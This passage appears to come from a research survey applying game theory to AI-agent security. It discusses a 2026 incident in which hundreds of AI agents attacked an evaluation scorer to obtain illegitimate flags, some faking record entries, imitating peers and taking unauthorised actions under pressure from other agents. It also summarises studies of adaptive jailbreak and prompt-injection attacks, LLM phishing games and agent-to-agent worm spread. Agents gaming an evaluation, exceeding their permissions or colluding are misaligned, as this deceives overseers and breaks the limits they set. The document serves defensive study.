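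The timing of the attack's decline doesn't show whether a defender could have stopped it by removing the coordinators. The eleven coordinators that the investigators identified as most important were all gone by early on 12 July, and the attack then wound down. But hundreds of other agents disappeared at the same time, and the attack had yielded little useful information about the scorer, so either of these could also explain the decline.

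The transcripts also give reason to doubt that agents wait for others to attack, which is what makes attacks substitutes. Wijk and colleagues report that agents did not seem to free-ride and often took up whatever work was available without asking whether it would help their own task. There was also some imitation. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task but gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. OpenAI found that agents influenced one another's reasoning through their messages, and describes an agent that hesitated over an unauthorised action until another agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

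The later model produces the curve without imitation, but a model with imitation might fit it too. Graber proposes a more direct test, which is to compare agents that arrived in the same hour and had the same time left, and see whether those that had received assignments attacked earlier or more often. The published data do not include which agents received assignments.

### Changing the environment instead of the agents

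More broadly, Graber proposes stopping attacks by changing the agents' environment, so that a defender doesn't need to know what the agents are like. In the threshold formula, the defender could change three things: the belief in a check, the effect of an attack on the record, and the hazard.

If the agents are certain that nobody will check where their answers came from, $\pi$ is zero and attacking has only a downside. No agent attacks, whatever its hazard, own effect or concern for others. But Graber does not recommend announcing that there will be no checks, because the test could then no longer catch cheating.

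The formula also implies that honest evaluators give agents more reason to tamper with the evidence by making an audit more convincing, because the expected audit is the reason to attack. In the audit games of earlier sections, by contrast, more auditing always made attacking less attractive. Making OpenAI's scorer as strict as the published benchmark would not have helped, because the agents already believed it was that strict.

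Graber prefers to prevent agents from altering the record. If neither a single attacker nor the whole group can alter it, the own and collective effects are both zero and the threshold becomes $\eta/\eta = 1$. An agent that sees some hazard then does not attack at any belief short of certainty. Partial protection also raises the threshold. For example, cutting the own effect from 2 to 0.2 and the collective effect from 7 to 0.7 raises it from 0.1 to about 0.53.

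This claim matters most for defence, since an unalterable log is a fixed measure that would work against a large class of agents. Graber admits that the result is close to true by definition, because the model's only benefit from an attack is changing the record. "Whatever the agents are like" therefore covers every value of the model's parameters but not every motive. The classifier tagged 66 of the 100 busiest-hour joiners as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 44 as exploring opportunistically. An agent with those motives could attack even with no hope of changing its record.

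A second problem is that agents act on the effect they expect an attack to have. By 13 July, about 7% of the transcripts contained small faked entries, mostly tests, but Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had erased the earlier evidence of where its flag came from. Hundreds attacked anyway, often with only a vague hope of finding something useful. So securing the record may not be enough. The agents also have to believe it is secure, and whether they do depends on what they are like.

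The remaining option is to raise the hazard. With an own effect of 2 and a collective effect of 7, agents with a belief of 0.5 stay out only if the hazard is at least 9, and agents with a belief of 0.9 only if it is at least 81. This option depends on the agents' beliefs and motives, but it leaves the evaluation credible. Graber takes up the economist Joshua Gans's suggestion to plant decoy records or credentials that no legitimate task would touch. The decoys alert the defender when an agent uses them.

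Here too, the hazard that matters is the one agents perceive. OpenAI's monitoring first raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the surge. Agents that watch others attack for days without consequences have good reason to lower their estimate of the risk, although Graber's model keeps it constant.

OpenAI also points to the environment's lack of a safe way for agents to give up on tasks that seem impossible. Graber's model takes arrivals at the board as given, so it cannot estimate how much adding one would help. But by the model's logic, an agent would have no reason to read the board if it could stop and receive at least as much credit as it expected from an illegitimate flag.

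One incident can rule out some explanations, as it did for the base model, but it cannot show which change would have prevented the attack. The agents expected a check, thought they might be able to get around it, and met no effective detection, all at once. About 95% of the agents involved also ran on the same research prototype, whose training had rewarded some similar kinds of cheating, so another model might have behaved differently in the same environment.

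Huang and colleagues provide some support for Graber's preferred measures. They tested whether research agents cheat and evade review, and they recommend keeping measurements outside the agent's control and recomputing results independently. This agrees with Graber's advice to protect the record and make sure detection works, but their experiment does not test the threshold.

The later model predicts that about a fifth of the agents were nearly certain that the scorer would check where their flags came from, and that between a tenth and a fifth hardly believed it. OpenAI could check this against the transcripts. If nearly all the agents turned out to be equally sure, differing beliefs could not explain why some attacked a day and a half before the rest.

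## What equilibrium means when the players are language models

The agents that attacked in July 2026 were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's scorer never made. Equilibrium analysis normally assumes that players don't make such mistakes. An equilibrium predicts what players will do only if their preferences are stable, their beliefs about the other side are correct, and they can find a best response to those beliefs. In the company's scanning game, the attacker must consistently value the customer data at 3, know that the engineer scans the web worker a quarter of the time, and work out that a web page and an email then have the same expected payoff. Tests on LLMs have found problems with all three conditions.

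### Preferences that change with the wording

In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3 405B on two games that security researchers often use. In the zero-sum game, two agents each picked one of two options. One agent won if the choices matched and the other won if they differed, so at equilibrium both choose at random and average zero. They ran every version ten times in each of five languages (English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese) and told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish.

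The agents' choices varied even though the payoffs stayed the same. Two "cooperative" agents tended to pick different options, so the same side kept losing, and changing the language could completely change how a model played. With only ten runs, even two equilibrium players would split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. But some combinations, such as two cooperative GPT-4o agents playing in French, gave nearly the same result in every run, which random play would rarely do.

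The other game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent received a penalty of 2 per round if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, while a lone defector received 0 and its partner 10. In theory, agents that know when the game ends should defect in every round. The agents mostly defected, but Claude, Llama and Mistral agents cooperated more as the rounds went on. Two cooperative Claude agents had the lowest penalties in English and the highest in the other four languages.

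Proverbio and colleagues also scored how much each model's results varied by language, with 1 for the least consistent model. GPT-4o scored 1 in the zero-sum game but 0.37 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it was the most consistent model. These scores compare models with one another and don't measure distance from equilibrium, but they suggest that a model's stability in one game is a poor predictor of its stability in another.

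Those models are now well out of date, but instructions about character still affect how agents behave in more recent work. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of one small model, Gemma-3-12B, play a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma and send each other messages. Agents with a benevolent persona never broke a promise to cooperate, neutral agents broke about 1% of their promises, and agents told to deceive broke 84%.

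Whoever writes an agent's prompt largely sets its preferences, and in a network of LLM agents an attacker may write part of that prompt. A game that treats the agent as a player with a fixed payoff leaves this out.

### Beliefs about the other side

A defender may not be able to predict what an agent will do next by reading its reasoning. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a classifier on the words in the deceptive agents' private reasoning, but it could not distinguish promises the agents meant to keep from those they did not. A classifier that used the model's internal activations separated the two perfectly, although the test included only 25 promises the agents meant to keep.

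Stronger models respond well to an opponent whose strategy they know. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) had LLMs play newly generated two-player betting games against fixed computer programs, sometimes with the program's full strategy in the prompt. On five games, the researchers could calculate the best possible response, and they scored each model from 0 (the worst response) to 1 (the best). GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 when it knew the strategy and 0.81 when it did not, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 and 0.71. (Scores above 1 come from sampling error.) The older Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 in both cases.

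A defender who publishes its scanning odds should expect a strong LLM attacker to exploit them fully. An attacker who has to guess the odds may do worse, at least at first. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, a 2026 paper, gives conditions under which agents that learn from past play eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. Because this result describes eventual behavior, it is little help in predicting an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

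### Working out the odds and not playing them

Finding a best response is often easy in small games, but equilibrium play also requires choosing at random with the right odds, and LLMs are bad at this. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a game in which a player in equilibrium chooses each of two actions half the time, even if its own prize for one of them is much larger. When that prize rose to eight times the base amount, the models chose the action with the larger prize 95–99.7% of the time. People chose it 96% of the time in an earlier experiment.

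The models often worked out the equilibrium but did not play it. In all 16 of the Gemma 4 replies that Foster read, the model calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. *Failure to Mix* (2025) had reported the same gap between reasoning and choice.

Foster then removed the strategic problem and told the models what odds to use. Whenever the odds were unequal, Haiku and Gemini picked the likelier option every time. If the company's engineer asked either model to scan the web worker on a quarter of jobs and the mail worker on the rest, it would presumably always scan the mail worker. An observant attacker can beat that fixed plan.

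The pattern changed when the models were shown their earlier choices. Gemma 4, asked to pick an option one time in three over ten decisions, picked it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. Chance would produce about 12 such sequences. An attacker who had counted the first nine scans could usually predict the tenth.

A tool that supplies random numbers nearly solved the problem when Foster specified the odds. When the models had to choose the odds themselves, an opponent could still gain about 4–14% over its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Gemma 4, for example, used the tool in only 7% of decisions once the prizes were lopsided. Haiku and Luna used it much more often, and Foster found no statistically clear way to exploit them.

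Larger models play better overall. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of their betting games, and the frontier models broke even against the equilibrium strategies. GPT-6 Astra gave up nothing in 99% of the decisions the team could score. But breaking even against an equilibrium opponent doesn't show that a player is hard to exploit. In the scanning game, an engineer who always scans the mail worker also loses exactly 0.75 to an attacker who plays the equilibrium odds.

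None of the models randomised as the equilibrium requires. The team gave each model the same prompt ten times at points where it should have randomised, and Astra varied its answer at only 9% of them. An opponent could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal by exploiting this, if Astra's other moves were at equilibrium. In the scanning game, the same failure to randomise would raise the worst-case loss by a third.

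Smaller models did much worse on a network security game. In *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies*, Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probabilities of placing decoys on the links of networks with 8 to 25 machines, after one machine had left. They measured exploitability, which here means how much more the defender would lose to the best attack path than under the equilibrium defence.

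| Defence | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Exact solver | 9 |
| Six small open models after training on solved games | 217–522 |
| Equal odds for every placement | 480 |
| Four small commercial models, untrained | 511–541 |
| The same six open models before training | 588–867 |
| Always the most central links | 636 |

No untrained model did better than spreading decoys evenly, but five of the six did after training. Concentrating decoys on the most central links also did worse than spreading them evenly, because the attacker could go around those links. The commercial models, which included GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were not the strongest available, and 38–57% of their answers were not valid sets of probabilities. In networks this small, an agent with access to ordinary software could solve the game exactly.

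The best current models can get close to the equilibrium value in a small game, but their choices are still too predictable for a defence that relies on randomness. It is safer to calculate the probabilities with a solver, draw an action with a random-number generator, and have the LLM carry it out.

### Choosing a prompt instead of an action

If a player acts through an LLM, what the player really chooses is the prompt. Zhu (2025), in *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, builds this into the definition of equilibrium. The attacker picks a prompt $x$, and the model turns it into a distribution over actions,

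$$\mu_A(a) = P_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid I_A, x, \theta),$$

where $I_A$ is what the attacker knows and $\theta$ stands for the model, which stays fixed. The defender does the same with a prompt $y$. If $U_A$ and $U_D$ are the resulting average payoffs, the pair $(x^*, y^*)$ is an LLM-Nash equilibrium when

$$U_A(x^*, y^*) \ge U_A(x, y^*) \quad\text{and}\quad U_D(x^*, y^*) \ge U_D(x^*, y)$$

for every available $x$ and $y$. A classical equilibrium has the same form, but the players choose the distributions directly.

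The scanning game shows the difference. Suppose each side has two prompts. The effects are invented for this example. The table gives the company's average loss, which is also the attacker's gain.

| | "Go for the biggest prize" (web page 20% of the time) | "Avoid the guard" (web page 90% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| "Guard the most valuable agent" (never scans the web worker) | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| "Be unpredictable" (scans the web worker 10% of the time) | 0.42 | 0.84 |

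The attacker does better with "Avoid the guard" whatever the engineer does, and the engineer's best reply is "Be unpredictable". That pair is the LLM-Nash equilibrium, and the engineer's loss is 0.84, compared with 0.75 in the classical equilibrium. The pair is stable only because the prompts are limited. An engineer who could set the scanning probabilities directly would always scan the web worker against this attacker and lose 0.30.

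Zhu proves that, against a fixed opponent, choosing actions freely is always at least as good as choosing prompts. Zhu also proves that an LLM-Nash equilibrium exists whenever each side has a finite set of prompts and can choose among them at random, because the prompts then serve as the actions in an ordinary finite game.

The engineer can close the gap by adding a prompt that tells the model to draw a random number and scan the web worker when the number is below 0.25. The loss then falls to 0.75 against either attacker prompt. The definition's practical weakness is that someone has to measure what each prompt makes the model do. Proverbio and colleagues' results suggest that just translating the prompt could make those measurements wrong.

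### An attacker who has to guess

*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) adds an order of play. Its example is an email scam aimed at a professor with a pending grant application. The attacker moves first, choosing a prompt that sets the email's tone, supposed sender and pretext, and an LLM writes the message. The professor's LLM agent then chooses a prompt for judging the message, perhaps one that tells it to check the sender's address, and either clicks the link or ignores it. In an LLM-Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker knows how the recipient will respond to each possible email and chooses its prompt accordingly.

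A real attacker would seldom know this, so Zhu also defines a conjectural equilibrium. The attacker has a family of possible recipients in mind, such as one who reacts to deadlines, one who avoids risk and one who defers to authority. Two conditions must hold:

- The attacker's prompt is the best one if its guess about the recipient is right.
- The guess is the member of the family that comes closest to the recipient's real behaviour, averaged over the emails that the prompt produces.

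Since the second condition covers only emails that the attacker sends, a false belief about other emails can last. For example, an attacker might correctly believe that the recipient clicks on 27% of deadline notices, but wrongly believe that the recipient clicks on 10% of friendly notes, when the true figure is 50%. The attacker sends only deadline notices, sees the expected 27% and has no reason to change. The success rate would nearly double if the attacker tried a friendly note, so a defender who looks at the logs might think the recipient is more cautious than they are. The success rate of about 25% in Zhu's own example comes from assumed probabilities, not from a test.

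### Predicting an attacker and guarding against the worst one

The trouble with preferences, beliefs and randomisation weakens equilibrium as a forecast. But an equilibrium of a zero-sum game also limits the defender's loss, and that limit doesn't depend on how the attacker thinks. The smallest loss that a defender can guarantee is the game's security level. In the scanning game, where the engineer scans the web worker with probability $p$, it is

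$$\min_p \max\{1-p,\; 3p\} = 0.75,$$

which the engineer reaches at $p = 1/4$. The maximum covers everything an attacker could do in the game, including acting at random or misreading the odds. The engineer has to make a truly random draw, but the attacker need not be rational.

Equilibria of general-sum games do not guarantee this protection, as in the earlier version of the game where the company loses 10 from an email leak. The table compares that game's two equilibrium rules with a rule that does protect the company.

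| Rule | Chance of scanning the web worker | Loss if the attacker acts as theory predicts | Loss if the attacker always uses email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced odds (Stackelberg) | Just under 1/4 | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| Nash equilibrium odds | 1/4 | 0.91 | 2.50 |
| Odds with the smallest worst-case loss | 1/11 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The last rule uses only the company's own losses, not the attacker's payoffs. Under it, the company loses the same amount as under the Nash rule when the attacker behaves as predicted, and much less when the attacker doesn't. Announcing the odds reduces losses further, but only if the attacker mistakenly uses email less than one time in eleven. An LLM attacker whose choice depends on the wording of its prompt could easily make that mistake more often.

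A less rational attacker can do more harm than a perfectly rational one. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) models attackers who usually, but not always, pick the better option. On an eight-node network, the defender's payoff was −48.9 against a perfectly rational attacker, −47.3 against one who chose almost at random and −51.2 against one in between.

Deterrence depends even more on the attacker's reasoning. In the FlipIt example, random resets averaging one every two hours made a rational attacker give up, which left the defender with a score of 0.5. But an attacker who strikes every hour anyway controls the agent about 79% of the time and scores about −1.2, while the defender's score falls to −0.29. Graber's threshold for agents that join an attack also depends on reasoning, specifically on what the agents believe about their chances.

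Predictions about LLM attackers can still be useful if the defender limits the loss from a wrong prediction. Suppose a common attack model uses email 80% of the time in tests of the zero-sum scanning game. An engineer who scans the mail worker on 90% of jobs would lose an average of 0.42 against that model and at most 0.90 against any other attacker. The odds that minimize the worst-case loss would give an average loss of 0.75 against any attacker. Always scanning the mail worker would lower the average loss to 0.20 if the prediction is right, but could raise it to 1 if the prediction is wrong.

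## Whether a fixed defence must fail against an attacker who adapts

A fixed defence does not always fail against an attacker who adapts. The random scan in the zero-sum scanning game and the symbol that Lee and Tiwari attached to messages are both fixed, but only the scan's guarantee still holds against such an attacker.

### Four kinds of defence

Researchers use "static" and "adaptive" for at least four kinds of defence.

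| Defence | Example in the four-agent company | What changes during an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Always scan the mail worker | Nothing |
| Fixed random policy | Scan the web worker on a random quarter of jobs | The draw, but not the odds |
| Fixed policy that reacts | Reset any worker that an audit flags | The action, but not the rule behind it |
| Retrained policy | Rewrite the scanning rule after each successful attack | The rule itself |

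A fixed rule and a fixed random policy are static because the attacker's actions don't change them, whereas reacting policies and retrained policies are adaptive. An attacker who knows how a policy reacts can exploit this, for instance by making a healthy agent look compromised so that the company resets it and loses its work. Retraining can surprise an attacker, but it needs examples, and the attacker may be able to supply misleading ones.

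John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any zero-sum game with a finite list of moves, the defender can get the best available guarantee from a fixed policy that picks moves at random with set probabilities. In games with many steps, the defender may have to react to what it sees, but the rule for reacting can stay the same. Retraining can still help the defender exploit an attacker's mistakes, but it can't improve the guarantee. The main argument for retraining is therefore that attackers will find moves the defender left out of the game.

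*PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes "defense-adaptive" attackers, who know how the defence works, from "iterative-adaptive" ones, who revise the attack after each attempt.

### The argument against fixed defences

The best evidence against fixed defences is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. The team tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by a user to make a model do something its developer forbids. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team chose an attack suited to each defence, gave it ample computing power, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

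Two defences that work by adding instructions to the prompt let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adapted ones. The study also included a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively beat the defence in every case, while the automated attack did so in 69%.

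The general argument against fixed defences has four premises:

1. The attacker can learn how the defence works or where it fails.
2. At least one attack gets past the defence.
3. Finding that attack and switching to it is cheap.
4. The defender can update fast enough to do better.

If the first three are true, a fixed defence will fail. The fourth is needed to show that an adaptive defence would be an improvement.

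### Learning the defence

Secrecy gave little protection in Nasr and colleagues' tests. One defence, MELON, relies on a check hidden from the attacker. The attacker succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the check and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

The best objection is that an attacker can know a defence and still not beat it. The defender can publish the odds in the scanning game and the audit odds for the hub and the leaf, as long as the attacker can't see each draw. Trial and error can also fail. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) used one LLM to keep rewriting an attack on another. Within 50 queries, the search found a version that always worked against GPT-4.1-mini with its strongest single prompt defence, but it had no success in 900 queries against Claude Sonnet 5.

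That second result depends on the attacker as well as the target. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the attacks on Claude, and a stronger model might have succeeded. Defenders can also control how much attackers learn from each attempt. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters that screen text for planted instructions, their attack program received the filter's confidence score after every try. A real defender could withhold that score.

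### Whether a gap always remains

Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows, roughly, that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) extends the theorem to AI and argues that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every prompt that would break a policy.

But a prompt that fools a model does no harm if the model can't carry out the harmful action. Matsuoka points out that Nasr and colleagues' results apply to defences that judge the meaning of text, not to every limit on what an agent can do. Even a completely compromised agent can't send a secret over a network connection that doesn't exist. Withholding the connection is the simplest kind of fixed rule, and an attacker can't get around it by rewording the attack.

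*AutoDojo* (2026) shows that fixed defences can differ widely in how well they resist an adaptive attack. The attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, 28.0% against PIGuard, which screens text, and 7.7% against Progent, which restricts the tools an agent can use. Restrictions can still leave gaps because agents need some dangerous permissions to do their jobs. For example, the company's mail worker must be able to open the customer database.

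A defender can also close gaps one by one. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when this process eventually closes all of them. They start with a finite list of $N$ possible attacks and make three assumptions. In each round, the defender has at least a probability $\epsilon$ of discovering any given attack that still works. Every discovery leads to a repair that works by the next round, and later updates never undo it. The probability that any attack still works after $t$ rounds is then at most

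$$N(1-\epsilon)^t,$$

which shrinks to zero, so the defender eventually covers the whole list with probability 1.

With 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, 231 rounds are enough to be 99% sure of having repaired them all. Ten times as many attacks would add only 46 rounds, but halving the chance of discovery would double the number of rounds. The chance of discovery therefore matters more than the number of attacks, and it may be tiny for an attack that depends on unusual wording.

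Repairs help most when they cover a whole family of attacks. Suppose each round tests one of the 1,000 attacks at random. If each repair fixes only the attack tested, fixing all 1,000 takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into 20 equal families and each repair fixes a whole family, it takes about 72 rounds on average.

The conclusion changes if the list of possible attacks keeps growing, as it does when developers give agents longer memories or new tools. Suppose each month's update makes one new attack possible and the defender repairs it a month later. Every attack eventually stops working, but there is always one that still works, and a persistent attacker can use it. Under similar assumptions, Majumdar and Chavan prove that the defender will eventually cover each attack, but this doesn't mean that all of them are ever covered at the same time.

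This is compatible with the Gödel argument. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* is about any single set of guardrails facing all possible prompts, whereas Majumdar and Chavan let the guardrails change. They also assume that repairs last, which is a strong assumption given the evidence they cite that further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

### What an attack costs

According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), jailbreaking most models took so little effort that real attackers usually didn't need more demanding methods. Some models are becoming harder to jailbreak. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. But AISI has found jailbreaks that work across many kinds of harmful request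 in every system it has tested.

A defence with gaps can still succeed if finding one costs more than it is worth. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a Stackelberg game about a single vulnerability. The defender first pays for two capabilities: a rate $m$ of discovering the vulnerability before anyone exploits it, and a rate $\mu$ of repairing the system after a compromise. The attacker sees both rates and chooses how much effort $a$ to put into the search. Effort costs $c_A$ per unit and finds the vulnerability at rate $ra$. If the attacker gets there first, the compromise lasts $1/\mu$ on average and is worth $v$ per unit of time. The attacker's expected payoff is

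$$\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m} - c_A\,a.$$

The first small amount of effort earns $vr/(m\mu)$ per unit and costs $c_A$. Later effort earns less, so the attacker gives up whenever

$$m\mu \ge \frac{vr}{c_A}.$$

In the paper's numerical example, $v = 4$ and $r$, $c_A$, $m$ and $\mu$ all start at 1. The threshold is 4 and the product of the defender's rates is 1, so the attacker searches and succeeds half the time. Doubling both rates would bring the product to 4 and end the attacks. Whether the defender should do this depends on the prices. The table uses the paper's formulas and its assumption that each unit of time spent compromised costs the defender 8.

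| Price per unit of discovery rate | Price per unit of repair rate | Defender's best plan | Chance of compromise | Average time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | Buy nothing | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 2 | Buy some of both and accept some attacks | 33% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | Double both rates and deter the attacker | 0% | 0 |

Deterrence prevents an expected loss of 4. It costs 2 at the lowest prices and would cost about 8 at the highest. At other prices, the defender should invest in only one of the two capabilities.

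When attacks take little effort to mount, speed of repair matters most. In one of the paper's tests, the cost of attacker effort falls to an eighth of its starting value, and the defender does best by spending only on faster repair. The chance of compromise is still above 70%, but the average time compromised is 0.30, compared with 0.79 if the defender can invest only in discovery.

The defender in this game commits to its rates in advance and never changes them, although it makes repairs in response to events. A company can therefore decide once how much to spend on an adaptive defence. The numbers are illustrative. As with random resets in FlipIt, the defence deters only an attacker who calculates whether attacking is worthwhile.

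### When weaker attacks are more tempting

Lowering an attack's chance of success can make attacking more attractive. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) studies two rival companies that can each plant text on their web pages to make an LLM search engine favour their products. The companies split a market worth 1 in each period. An attack costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$. If only one company's attack succeeds, that company takes the whole market. If both succeed, the search results get worse, users leave, and the market shrinks to a fraction $\beta$ of its value.

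Each company holds back as long as the other does, but after a single attack both attack forever. Let $\delta$ be the value of next period's profit relative to this period's. Restraint lasts if

$$\delta \ge \frac{p-2c}{p+(1-\beta)p^2}.$$

Suppose $c = 0.02$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.6$. If attacks succeed 90% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.56 and neither company attacks. A defence that cuts the success rate to 40% raises the right-hand side to 0.68, and both attack. When both companies attack, a lower success rate means less damage to the market, so each has less to lose by attacking first. To stop the attacks, the defence would have to cut the success rate below about 12%.

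Hu also considers companies that can choose the strength of their attacks, up to a cap set by the defence. With these numbers, they would choose a success rate of about 42%, so lowering the cap from 90% to 50% would achieve nothing. Hu calls this a futile defence region. Raising the cost of an attack from 2% to just over 4% of the market would work better, because companies would then continue to refrain from attacking at any success rate.

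The paradox requires rivals to expect to keep meeting and to see each other's attacks. An attacker who strikes once and disappears has no future profits to protect and attacks whenever $p$ is above $2c$, so lowering $p$ never makes attacking more tempting. Most people who plant instructions to steal data are probably attackers of this kind, whereas companies competing for an agent's recommendations are closer to the rivals in Hu's model.

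### Whether the defender can keep up

Repairing a defence after an attack succeeds does not protect the first victim, so Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, try to anticipate attacks. They treat a conversation as a game in which the defender commits to each reply and the attacker then chooses the next message. After a safe exchange, their program simulates messages an attacker might send next and tests them on the model. It stores the ones that work, along with any real attacks that succeeded, and refuses new messages that are similar to them in meaning.

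The aim is a local equilibrium, in which an attacker gains almost nothing by varying the current message. Nobody can search all possible conversations, so the guarantee covers only the variations the program has explored.

In 200 rounds against DeepSeek-V3, the stronger of two automated attackers averaged 79.0 jailbreaks without the defence and 39.4 with it. The share of jailbreaks the defence prevented fell from 71% in runs of 50 rounds to 62% in runs of 100 and 50% in runs of 200. On Llama-3.1-70B, jailbreaks in 100 rounds fell only from 33.8 to 27.2, a difference that could be due to chance, with five runs with the defence and five without. Han and Zhu did not measure how often the program refuses harmless messages.

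*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a defence that learns from past attacks. A judge, run as a separate call to the agent's own model, reads the record of each finished task. If the agent did something harmful, the defence turns the failure into a general rule about what to check and how to respond. It groups related rules under broader ones. Before each new task, it adds the most relevant rules to the agent's prompt, so the model needs no retraining.

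Fixed guards can look better than they are when they are judged only on plain harmful requests. In tests, Llama Guard 3, which screens requests, cut the success rate of such requests to DeepSeek V4 Flash from 25.9% to 2.8%. But X-Teaming, an automated attacker that revises its requests, succeeded 39.9% of the time against Llama Guard 3 and 35.2% against SafeHarbor, a guard that looks up safety rules. A second attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded against both more than 90% of the time.

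The next table compares the evolving defence with the best of four fixed guards in each case. All figures are attack success rates.

| Model and attacker | No defence | Best fixed guard | Evolving defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
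| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The evolving defence did best every time, but its lead was large only on DeepSeek and against one attacker on GLM. On Kimi K3, the best fixed defence was within four percentage points of the evolving one.

The defence also kept much of its benefit when it stopped learning. In one test on GLM-5.2, X-Teaming succeeded against 23.4% of targets when there was no defence, 13.4% when the program stopped adding rules after the first 100 targets, and 9.4% when it kept adding them. The fixed list of rules therefore provided 10 of the 14 percentage points of improvement. These totals slightly understate the value of continued learning, because the two versions were identical for the first 100 targets.

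Learning also has drawbacks. The program starts with no rules, so the earliest attacks in a series tend to succeed. Le and colleagues expect it to do worse against attacks unlike any it has seen, and they cite research in which attackers compromised agents of this type by planting false experiences in their memories. Like *Self-Evolving Defense*, *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) turns failures into new defences, and it reports that they stay effective against adaptive attacks.

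### Training against an attacker that keeps changing

A defender can also adapt before the system goes into use. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, over ten rounds. In each round, a program searched for new planted instructions that still worked on the model, and the model then trained on them. The reward also counted progress on the user's task, so the model could not score well by refusing everything.

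To see what each side's adaptation contributed, the team held one side fixed at a time:

| What changed during training | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Only the attacker | 27.3% | 66.2% |
| Only the defender | 40.4% | 0% |

The result in the last row is misleadingly good because the defender only had to learn a fixed set of attacks. In a separate comparison, a defender trained on fixed attacks let through 9.7% of attacks, while one trained against a changing attacker let through 4.2%. The middle row shows an attacker steadily improving against a defender that doesn't change. However, that defender had not yet been through the ten rounds of training, so the 66.2% doesn't show how a fully trained one would perform.

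In a better test of that question, Yang and colleagues held the trained model fixed and ran two sets of attacks that adapt to their target. The attacks succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for another model trained on varied attacks, with six kinds of adaptive attack succeeding less than 10% of the time. Both defences are fixed once in use, like the systems that MaMa designs, and most of the adaptive attacks against them failed.

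It is unclear how well they would do against a more determined attacker. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the same two sets of attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 18.9% and 17.5% of the time, whereas Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The set-ups differ, but a gap that wide suggests a figure such as 8.1% depends heavily on how hard the attacker tried. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left cost out of their study, so their 96% doesn't show how many attackers could afford to match it.

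The evidence suggests that a fixed defence will probably fail against a capable attacker who can keep trying if it works by recognising bad text and its designers tested it only on known attacks. The evidence does not show that every fixed defence must fail. There is better support for fixed limits on an agent's actions and for training against attacks that change, though neither has reduced attackers' success rates to zero.

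### From one agent to a network

All of these experiments attacked a single model or agent. To apply the results to a network, a defender also needs to know how many other agents a compromised agent contacts and how quickly it is cleaned up. With five contacts and 50% clean-up per cycle, the reproduction number is ten times the success rate. Yang and colleagues' two tests of the same defence found success rates of 8.1% and 12.4%, which give reproduction numbers of 0.81, where the attack dies out, and 1.24, where it spreads. Both reproduction numbers could be too low if the attack, like the OpenClaw worm, also spreads through agents that block its command.

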